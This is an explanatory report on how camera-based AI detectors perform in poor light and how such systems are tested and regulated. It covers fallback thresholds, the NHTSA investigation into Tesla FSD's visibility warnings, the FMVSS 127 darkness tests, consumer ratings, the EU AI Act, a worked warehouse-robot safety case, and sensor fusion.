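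If the plan tolerates an error rate of 5 percent, the cautious choice is to hand over 40 percent of the scenes, where the upper end of the 95 percent interval is only about 3 percent. Handing over 30 percent gives 28 errors in 700 answers, which is a rate of 4 percent, but the interval extends to 5.5 percent. The tester then sets the threshold at the confidence for the chosen row and repeats the test on new scenes, because a threshold chosen for its results on one set of pictures usually does somewhat worse on the next.

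Each light level needs its own curve, because an average over mostly bright pictures can hide failures in the dark. The plan also needs an upper limit on the share of pictures handed over. A phone app can ask its user to switch on a lamp and try again, but a car that leaves the driver to read two signs in five is of little use. If no point on the curve meets both limits, the model isn't usable at that light level.

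A car passing under street lamps may cross a light trigger's threshold every few seconds, turning the fallback on and off repeatedly. Using two thresholds prevents most of this switching, for example by starting the fallback below 5 lux and ending it only above 10.

### Two exposures as an alarm

A consistency check can also run while the system is in use. The camera photographs the same scene twice, the second time with a different shutter time or gain, and the model labels both pictures. If the labels differ, the system raises an alarm. This works even with a model that gives only a label. (Lens, described earlier, also takes several exposures, but uses confidence to choose one of them.)

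Suppose the labels differ on 110 of the 1,000 dark scenes. The first label was wrong in 70 of these and right in 40, so the alarm catches 70 of the 160 errors. It misses the other 90 because the model gives both pictures the same wrong label. The error rate among the 890 remaining answers is still about 10 percent.

Errors repeat because the same network labels both pictures, and the pictures have much in common. The pedestrian's coat, for example, is equally dark in both. A model that answers "no person" whenever a picture is dark will give that answer twice. Strong glare may wipe out the same part of both pictures. The eye-scan classifiers described earlier also repeated many of their mistakes.

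The choice of exposures affects how many errors the alarm finds. Two shots at identical settings differ mainly in their random noise, so the model is likely to make the same mistake on both. If the settings are too far apart, one picture may be almost black and the labels will differ all the time. Objects also move between shots, and they move further when the first exposure is longer. To measure how many errors the alarm misses, a tester needs to photograph labelled scenes with several pairs of settings and count, for each pair and light level, the errors that are the same in both shots.

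### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

A US regulator is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects when its cameras can't see well enough. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect impaired camera vision and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. In one of them, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles at about 2.4 million and described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

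On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the agency's last investigative step. By then the case covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also defines the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

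The conditions were glare, fog and airborne dust, not darkness. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, limits the case to conditions that the car cannot clear and notes that headlights may clear darkness. The investigation is therefore not evidence about how FSD performs at night, but the same kind of failure, an impaired camera without a timely warning, could also happen in the dark.

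In much of the letter, NHTSA asks for the measurements described in this section. It wants the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the detector. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction, and how long after that it alerts the driver. These times matter as much as the threshold, because a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second. Finally, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking, and whether those changes affected the number of missed cases. A less sensitive threshold would usually mean fewer false alarms but more misses.

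An alarm also has to get the driver's attention. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks Tesla about the accuracy of public claims that could lead drivers to expect too much, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A cabin camera checks that the driver is watching the road, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) points out that, according to Tesla's manual, this check does not activate in poor lighting. A system that hands over to the driver at night may therefore have one fewer way to check whether the driver is ready.

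Tesla's side is known mainly through NHTSA's account. Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Its analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA (2026) closed the first phase, it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its closing summary also cites Tesla's April 2025 claim that a method called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the harmful effect of glare on its cameras.

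Nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings fail, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD met glare or fog and warned in time. NHTSA also believes that such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all of them uniformly.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA gave it more time for some of them, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). A Digital Trends timeline from October 2026 lists no recall or closure in this case. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which is supposed to control speed better in bad weather, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). That claim doesn't cover whether the car warns the driver in time when its cameras are impaired.

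## Official tests and rules that cover poor light

NHTSA, which is investigating Tesla's warnings, has also written a rule that tests whether a car brakes for a pedestrian in the dark. The rule sets the light, the speeds and the result a car must achieve. Two consumer rating programmes run similar tests, which are not legally binding. Other official texts, including the EU's AI Act, call for evidence that a system is accurate and robust but let its maker set the light levels and the pass mark.

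### The darkness tests in FMVSS 127

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 covers automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough. It applies to new cars, light trucks and small buses of up to 4,536 kilograms. The full text is in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* on eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations.

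For the dark tests, the light on the track, excluding the car's own headlamps, may be "any level at or below 0.2 lux", which is about the light of a full moon. The tester runs the tests with the low beams on, and separately with the high beams on. There are three scenarios, with an adult mannequin as the target.

| Scenario in the dark | Speed of the car, km/h | Speed of the mannequin, km/h | Distance at the start of a run at top speed |
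|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | 10 to 60 | 5 | 67 m |
| Stands in the car's path, facing away | 10 to 55 | 0 | 61 m |
| Walks ahead of the car in the same direction | 10 to 65 | 5 | 67 m |

Each run begins four seconds before the car would reach the mannequin:

starting distance = 4 s × (speed of the car − speed of the mannequin along the road)

The car passes if it warns the driver and brakes by itself so that it "does not collide with the pedestrian test mannequin". NHTSA may choose any speed in the range, and the car must pass every run. A car that slows from 40 km/h to 10 km/h before touching the mannequin fails, even though it has only a sixteenth of the energy it had at 40 km/h.

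Even with a strict pass rule, the test provides limited evidence. If a tester makes one run at every 5 km/h step, the three scenarios and two headlamp settings add up to 66 runs. By the rule of three, 66 runs without contact support only the claim that the car hits the mannequin in fewer than about 4.5 percent of such runs.

The rule also has no tests between 0.2 lux and 2,000 lux, the minimum for its daylight tests. That gap of 13.3 stops includes dusk and lit streets. Only the daylight tests include the child mannequin, which steps out from behind parked cars, and the adult mannequin that crosses from the left at 8 km/h. NHTSA does not test in rain or fog, or while driving towards a low moon.

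Two further tests check that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily, one at a steel plate on the road and one between two parked cars. Both take place in daylight, so a car that braked for every dark shape at night could pass all the pedestrian tests.

The standard also requires the car to check continuously for malfunctions, including "performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions", and to show the driver a warning light if it finds one. The car must also show the light if it lowers its own performance below what the standard requires. Darkness is not an obstruction, so the light would not come on if the detector misses people in the dark and the car does not register the failure.

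### Changes to the standard in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and amended it that November. The amendments, described in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), mainly clarified the warning signals and corrected the scenario with parked cars. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal court to review the standard. The new administration then froze pending regulations, and NHTSA's notice of the same title (2025) delayed the amendments' effective date. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, but the deadline for carmakers did not change.

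That deadline is 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving both dates back two years, to September 2031 and September 2032. The proposal is open to comment for 60 days after publication, and 2029 remains the legal date until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final, and Land Line's *NHTSA* reports the new dates as if they already applied.

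Poor light is part of the reason for the delay. NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but it gives no failure rates. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA fears that some could not certify theirs in time and would have to stop selling them. The proposal would also clarify how far a car's speed may differ from the intended test speed, and add a procedure for checking that the car detects a malfunction and alerts the driver.

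The carmakers' best-known objection, that it is unrealistic to require a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, has little to do with darkness. It appears in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report that also gives NHTSA's earlier estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had already called the 2029 deadline unnecessarily late. IIHS (2024) had asked NHTSA to require pedestrian detection in the dark.

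Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have voluntarily fitted it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) that they sell in the United States. Fitting a system is much less demanding than passing the tests in FMVSS 127.

### The ratings from IIHS and Euro NCAP

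IIHS introduced a night test in 2022. An adult mannequin crosses an unlit track in front of a car driving at 20 or 40 km/h, or stands at the edge of the lane as the car approaches at 40 or 60 km/h. IIHS runs the test with low beams and with high beams. It gives credit for the speed a car loses before contact, so a car can earn a fair rating without always stopping in time. In the first round, 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top rating at night, while 19 had earned it by day.

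Euro NCAP, which publishes the European star ratings for car safety, added night tests for pedestrians in 2018. In one test in the protocols used up to 2025, a pedestrian crosses under street lamps in front of a car with its low beams on. In another, the pedestrian walks along an unlit road and the car has its high beams on. The crossing tests run from 10 to 60 km/h, and a car earns points for avoiding the pedestrian or, at higher speeds, for slowing down enough. Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings in January 2026, and the braking tests now count towards the "crash avoidance" part.

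A Euro NCAP crossing result is hard to compare with one from FMVSS 127 because the street lamps light the pedestrian from above and make them visible from beyond headlamp range. A car could do well under the lamps and still hit the mannequin on an unlit track. Anyone citing such a result should give the protocol year, the scenario and the headlamp setting, since a star rating combines these results with much else.

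### Crashes on unlit roads

Track tests use a standard mannequin on a clean, dry road. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes to find out whether automatic emergency braking prevents real crashes. She chose model year 2017 to 2020 vehicles with optional pedestrian braking, so she could compare cars of the same model with and without it.

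One of her two methods counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year. The other didn't need to know how much each car was on the road. It compared pedestrian crashes with crashes that the braking could not have affected:

odds ratio = (pedestrian crashes / unaffected crashes, with braking) / (pedestrian crashes / unaffected crashes, without braking)

If cars with the system had 73 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 crashes the system doesn't affect, and cars without it had 100, the ratio would be 0.73, a 27 percent reduction.

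Cars with the system had 25 to 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, depending on the method. The odds of a pedestrian crash were 32 percent lower in daylight and 33 percent lower in the dark or at dawn and dusk where there was street lighting. Cicchino found no difference between cars with and without the system either on unlit roads in the dark or where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more.

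These results are a good reason to test at 0.2 lux as well as under street lamps. They don't prove that the braking never helps on an unlit road, because a smaller benefit could go undetected in a subset of the crashes. Unlit roads are also often fast, so speed may explain some of the missing benefit. Buyers who paid for the option may have driven differently from those who didn't, but that alone would not easily explain a benefit that disappears in the dark. The cars are now six to nine years old, and newer systems may do better.

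Clothing can also change the result. In tests that IIHS published in January 2025, three cars approached a mannequin in different outfits, some with reflective material, on a dark track and under two levels of added light. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 percent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips help human drivers see pedestrians, but they seemed to interfere with some of the systems, and a test that uses only one outfit could miss this.

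### Why a braking test doesn't isolate the classifier

All these tests and crash figures concern whole vehicles. A car can pass even if its classifier is unstable, because cars usually have software between the classifier and the brakes that follows each object from frame to frame, combines the camera with other sensors and decides when to act.

Suppose the software brakes once the classifier has reported a pedestrian in ten frames in total. A classifier that misses every second frame reaches ten after 20 frames, or two-thirds of a second at 30 frames per second. A car at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.9 g needs about 16 metres to stop, so it has to start braking roughly one second before impact. The test run begins four seconds before impact, which leaves about three seconds to detect the mannequin. The car easily passes the test, even though the classifier changed its label in every frame.

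Another sensor can also make up for a camera's weakness in poor light. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that a research car with an added thermal camera, which senses heat instead of visible light, passed every pedestrian scenario in FMVSS 127. Three ordinary cars from 2024 each failed at least two of the night scenarios. The thermal camera came from Teledyne, which sells such cameras, and a comparison of four vehicles can't show how cars in general would do. If a car passes because of a thermal camera, the result doesn't show how well its ordinary camera and classifier work in the dark.

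A failed run is just as hard to interpret. The headlamps may light the mannequin too late, or the designers may have set the software to brake only once detection is more certain, to reduce false alarms. Land Line reports that truck drivers complained to US regulators about one kind of false alarm, braking for the shadow of an overpass. With either cause of failure, the classifier may have labeled the mannequin correctly in every frame where it was visible.

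To separate these causes, a tester with access to the car's software can record the camera images and the classifier's output during each run. The crossing scenario in FMVSS 127 suits this well because the same mannequin walks the same path in daylight, with low beams and with high beams. The tester can pair frames taken at the same distance, use the daylight frame as the reference, and calculate how often the labels agree at each distance. If the labels agree at 40 metres but the car still hits the mannequin, a change in labels at that distance probably isn't the cause. A second daylight run shows how often labels change for reasons other than light.

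### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets its strictest technical requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, and a fallback for darkness would count as such a plan.

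In Article 15, "consistently" means that accuracy and robustness hold up over the life of the system, not that results agree between light levels. A classifier whose accuracy stays steady while its labels change could arguably satisfy that wording. An agreement rate is therefore useful evidence of robustness, but the article doesn't explicitly require one.

The Act sets no lux level or minimum accuracy. The maker must set its own, because Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The instructions for use must state the accuracy, how the maker measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, an obvious one for a camera system being poor light. The technical file must contain dated and signed test reports. A lighting test with a pass mark set beforehand in writing and results for each light level would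 supply much of this information.

Whether Article 15 applies depends on what the system is for. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Two groups of systems count as high-risk:

- Systems for uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as safety components in the management of road traffic. A camera system that detects stopped cars in a tunnel could fall under this heading. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, and the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.
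- AI that serves as a safety component of a product under the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if those laws require an outside body to assess it. Some lifts and medical devices are examples. For these, the EU has moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A phone app that describes pictures to people with low vision would often be in neither group, but it could be in the second if its maker sells it as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

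Article 15 does not apply directly to products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws, which the Act lists in a separate part of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker's pedestrian detector therefore does not have to meet Article 15 by 2 August 2028. The carmaker's duties come from vehicle law and will change only when that law does. The Act treats civil aviation in the same way.

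### Standards that a lighting test can support

Four technical documents describe in more detail what evidence a developer might collect. None of them sets a light level or a pass mark.

ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys ways of measuring it, including statistical tests like those in the earlier sections. Its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that an output stays within limits for every input in a given range. A test at six light levels cannot rule out a flip between two of them, but a proof can. Suppose software multiplies the pixel values by a factor k, and for one picture the gap between the classifier's two highest scores is

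margin(k) = 2k − 0.6

The margin is positive for every k above 0.3, so the label cannot change until the picture is about 3.8 stops darker. A real network has no such simple formula, so the method calculates a lower bound for the margin over the whole range. If that bound is above zero, the label cannot change within that range. If it is below zero, the result may be inconclusive, because the true margin can be higher than the bound. The proof covers only the change it models, so the developer still needs photographs.

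ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a dark coat on an unlit road. Developers following the standard look for such triggering conditions, assess the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards. A lighting test can show the light level and distance at which recognition begins to fail, and adding blur or glare to the test may reveal a hazard nobody had listed. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them.

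ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. ISO can publish this type of document faster than a full standard. It asks developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, check that the data suit those requirements, and build a reasoned argument from the evidence. For poor light, a requirement might name the darkest level and the longest distance at which the model must recognise a pedestrian. The test record then shows how many pictures cover that combination and whether the model met the requirement. The specification also covers monitoring after release, so a test should be repeatable when the camera or the model changes.

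In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications, which assist a person, and Level 2 applications, which work with a person as a team. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent them, and test whether the model's output stays stable under small changes and in unusual conditions. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, the operating conditions would have to include a range of light levels. The agreement rate at each level, down to the darkest, would be direct evidence of stability, and accuracy near the darkest level would show whether the range is too wide.

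| Instrument | What it covers | Light specified | Pass mark | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Whole vehicle: pedestrian braking up to 65 km/h in the dark tests | At most 0.2 lux; low and high beams separately | Warning, automatic braking and no contact | US law; applies from 1 September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 |
| IIHS night test | Whole vehicle: pedestrian braking at 20 to 60 km/h | Unlit track; low and high beams | Rating based on speed lost | None; consumer rating since 2022 |
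| Euro NCAP night tests | Whole vehicle: pedestrian braking | Up to 2025: street lamps with low beams, or unlit road with high beams | Points for avoiding contact or slowing down | None; consumer rating, with night tests since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems; not directly road vehicles or aircraft | None | The provider sets and justifies it | EU law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
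| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | None | None | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault in road vehicles | None | The developer sets and justifies it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | None | The developer sets and justifies it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation, Levels 1 and 2 | The applicant defines the range | The applicant proposes it | Guidance, not binding by itself |

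## Deciding whether a model is fit for a safety-relevant use

Most official rules set no pass mark for the model itself, so someone has to decide whether its results are good enough for a particular use. Safety engineers justify this decision in a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a specific setting. The safety case needs approval before the system goes into use, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that it must be maintained for as long as the system runs.

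### A warehouse robot that has to see people

In this invented example, a robot carries goods through a warehouse and relies on one camera and a person detector to stop for people. Each time a person is in the robot's path counts as one encounter. The detector misses the person if it doesn't recognise them in time for the robot to stop. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 encounters, about a year's work.

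| Light | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Encounters | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 90% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 90 |
| Dim | 9% | 1% | 9,000 | 90 |
| Dark | 1% | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| All | 100% | 0.38% | 100,000 | 380 |

The overall rate weights each miss rate by its share of encounters:

overall miss rate = 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.38%

Encounters in the dark are 1 percent of the total but account for 53 percent of the misses. A cleaner who works only when the lamps are off faces a miss rate of one in five, 200 times that of a colleague on the day shift. The warehouse therefore needs a limit on the miss rate at each light level as well as an overall one.

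The share of time spent in each lighting condition matters as much as the test results. If broken lamps raise the dark share from 1 to 3 percent and lower the bright share to 88 percent, the overall miss rate doubles to 0.78 percent, even though the detector hasn't changed. A simple average of the three miss rates would be 7 percent, which would apply to a warehouse that is dark a third of the time.

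### A short safety case for the robot

To set the tolerable miss rate, the warehouse has to start from the harm. Suppose it tolerates at most 3 injuries per million encounters. It expects 1 miss in 1,000 to injure someone, because the robot is slow, people usually step aside and a bumper stops the robot on contact. Then

tolerable miss rate = tolerable injury rate / chance that a miss injures someone = 0.000003 / 0.001 = 0.3%

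| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm | The robot drives into a person |
| Error that leads to it | The detector recognises the person too late or not at all |
| Light in which it arises | Mostly in the dark, which accounts for 200 of every 380 misses |
| Tolerable rate | 0.3% overall, and 2% at any one light level |
| Evidence | 10 misses in 10,000 bright test encounters, 10 in 1,000 dim ones and 100 in 500 dark ones |
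| What remains unknown | Whether a miss in the dark is more likely to injure someone; how well the detector recognises people who are crouching or half hidden |

On this evidence, the robot is not safe enough to work in all three kinds of light. It exceeds both limits.

Misses in the dark could also be more likely to cause injury, because people see the robot less well and may not step aside. If 1 in 100 misses in the dark injures someone, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the other misses, the 200 misses in the dark would cause an average of 2 injuries a year and the other misses 0.18.

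Published safety cases are longer but have a similar core. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) covers the pedestrian recognition component of an automatic emergency brake. Its main claim is that the component meets its assigned safety requirements within its operating conditions. One part of the argument covers the component's development and another covers its deployment. For the robot, the deployment part would have to show that the robot's camera has the same settings as the test camera and that a detection reaches the brakes.

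A safety case can look complete and still have gaps. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) translated part of a pedestrian detector's safety case into formal logic, tried to prove it, and found that the argument depended on claims nobody had written down. In the warehouse, one such claim might be that the people in the test dressed like the staff. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) notes that developers often reuse the structure of earlier cases to save effort, which makes it easy to copy a claim that no longer fits. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, teams also sometimes write the argument just to document decisions they have already made.

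### Accept, restrict or add light

The next table compares some of the options. The last two columns assume that each measure works as described in the text below.

| Option | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the robot as it is | 100,000 | 380 | 0.38% |
| Stop the robot whenever it is dark | 99,000 | 180 | 0.18% |
| Add a darkness alarm that works 95% of the time | 100,000 | 190 | 0.19% |
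| Light the dark aisles to the dim level | 100,000 | 190 | 0.19% |
| Light the whole warehouse to the bright level | 100,000 | 100 | 0.10% |

Accepting the robot is reasonable only if it meets both limits with some allowance for chance, and this one doesn't.

Restricting the model's operating conditions is the simplest remedy. If the warehouse parks the robot whenever the lamps are off, 180 misses remain in 99,000 encounters. That figure is based on 20 misses in bright and dim light, and its 95 percent interval is about 0.11 to 0.28 percent, entirely below 0.3 percent. The interval for dim light alone reaches 1.8 percent, just below the 2 percent limit. A parked robot can still trip someone in a dark aisle, so it needs a small light.

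The alarm is less certain, because it stops the robot in only 950 of the 1,000 dark encounters. If the detector also misses 20 percent of people in the other 50, that adds 10 misses, for a total of 190. But the alarm may fail in the same encounters where the person is hardest to see. In the worst case, the detector misses all 50 people, which raises the total to 230 and the miss rate in the dark to 5 percent, over the limit. The tester therefore has to test the alarm and the detector on the same encounters. If the alarm also goes off in 1 percent of the bright and dim encounters, it causes 990 needless stops a year, more than the 950 useful ones, and the staff may be tempted to switch it off.

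Adding lamps reduces the misses without stopping the robot, and it helps staff see the robot. But lamps can fail, cast hard shadows or dazzle the camera by reflecting off a vest. Motion-activated lamps must reach full brightness before the robot arrives. Testing the detector on a few photographs from the relit aisles would show whether it does as well there as in the original test. Brightening software and longer exposures are cheaper than lamps, but they change the images the detector receives, so they also require a new test.

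### Retrain the model

Retraining can make a model more accurate in poor light without making it much more consistent. In *Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation*, Liu, Das and colleagues (2026) adapted the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in a picture instead of labelling the whole picture. They left most of SAM unchanged, but retrained the part that draws the outlines and added a small trainable module that emphasises edges. Each training example paired an original picture with a version in altered light, and the training penalised errors in either outline as well as any difference between the two.

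The score is the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them

If two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the overlap is 80 / 120, or 67 percent. The table gives the average overlap in percent on the original pictures and at three strengths of altered light. The last column shows the share of the original score that the model lost at the severe setting.

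| Pictures | Model | Original | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Loss at severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | SAM | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 53.2 | 1.9% |
| | Retrained | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 0.7% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | SAM | 66.3 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 1.8% |
| | Retrained | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 0.8% |
| VOC (everyday objects) | SAM | 61.3 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 1.8% |
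| | Retrained | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 1.7% |
| Unity (rendered apartments) | SAM | 60.5 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 1.0% |
| | Retrained | 87.6 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 0.9% |

The retrained model's outlines are much better everywhere, but SAM had lost less than 2 percent of its score at the severe lighting setting, so retraining could not reduce that loss by much. On VOC, retraining only the outline-drawing part raised the score on unaltered pictures from 61.3 to 73.4 but increased the loss at the severe setting from 1.8 to 2.3 percent. Outside the rendered apartments, that setting changes the exposure by at most 1.5 stops, and it makes some pictures lighter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their altered light is milder than real conditions.

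They also tested a newer version, SAM 3, on real night photographs from ACDC. Retraining it on COCO pictures with computed lighting changes raised the overlap at night from 66.2 to 74.3 percent. This is the most relevant result for poor light. However, the same training added 6 points on ordinary COCO pictures and helped about as much in fog as at night, so much of the gain may come from better outlines in general.

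None of these scores measures whether the model would notice a person, which is the main thing the robot needs it to do. The researchers gave the model a point on each object and a box around it, so it didn't have to find or name the objects itself. They also warn that strong sensor noise can hide real edges and that their module may amplify the noise.

A retrained detector needs a full new test, including in bright light. Suppose retraining cuts the robot's miss rate in the dark from 20 to 5 percent, which prevents 150 misses a year. If it also raises the miss rate in bright light from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, it adds 90 misses a year, offsetting more than half of that gain. The test scenes must not appear in the training data.

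Dark training pictures are hard to label because people struggle to see what is in them. An infrared camera can help during training even if the finished product doesn't include one. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes earlier systems in which a "teacher" network that uses both ordinary and infrared pictures trains a "student" network that uses only ordinary ones.

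### Cameras alone or more sensors

Tesla is the best-known advocate of using only cameras. Elon Musk, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, argues that camera vision became so good that radar added more noise than useful signal, and that people also drive with eyes and a brain. The comparison with people suggests that driving by sight is possible, but it doesn't show that a particular camera and network do it well enough in the dark.

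Tesla's main evidence is its crash record. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, compared with Tesla's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US car. Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic braking on travelled about 2.1 million miles. Compared with those cars, FSD's advantage falls from about 7 times to about 2.5 times. The FSD figures are for cars with a supervising driver, and they aren't broken down by lighting conditions. They also compare FSD with manual driving, not cameras alone with cameras plus radar, so they can't show whether another sensor would help.

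Cost is a stronger argument for using cameras alone. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) points out that combining sensors means buying several and calibrating them to each other. A faulty sensor can also make the combined result worse. *RAF* (2026) found that adding a camera to lidar and radar sometimes reduced accuracy in bad weather, apparently because the weather obscured the camera's view. Its system reduces this problem by estimating how reliable each sensor is at the moment.

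The case for more sensors is that some of them work in total darkness. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, so both supply their own signal. Thermal cameras also work without light, although people stand out less against surroundings at a similar temperature. Fog and dust scatter laser light, so Jalopnik overstates lidar's reliability when it argues that conditions such as glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes that the robotaxi company Waymo uses laser sensors as well as cameras.

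Researchers who combine sensors report substantial gains:

- In bad weather, adding lidar to one system with a camera and radar raised its detection score from 41.5 to 66.4 out of 100, according to *RAF*.
- *DepthVision* (2025) turned lidar readings into pictures and combined them with camera images taken at night. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B then detected safety-critical objects with 66.7 percent accuracy instead of 53.3.
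- In a roadside system with headlights shining into the camera at night, the camera's confidence fell sharply while the lidar remained stable, as *CLIFE* (2026) reports. The camera was still useful for finding pedestrians in the lidar's blind spots and for recognising wheelchair users.
- *SAMFusion* (2025) improved night-time pedestrian detection by 15.2 percent by adding camera data to the 3D points from its other sensors when proposing where objects might be. Cameras can thus contribute even at night.

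The evidence favours a second sensor for systems that must work in the dark, but a third of the answers in *DepthVision* were still wrong. Most of these figures come from the developers of the systems that combine sensors.

For the warehouse robot, suppose a lidar detector misses 5 percent of people in the dark, and the robot stops if either detector finds someone. If the two detectors fail independently, both miss the person in 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent, of dark encounters, which leaves 10 misses instead of 200. But the lidar doesn't help if a pallet hides the person from both sensors. The robot will also make more needless stops.

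The investigation by NHTSA, the US regulator, may reveal more of what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for all the material underlying an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to that question. The title alone is not evidence of what the document concludes.

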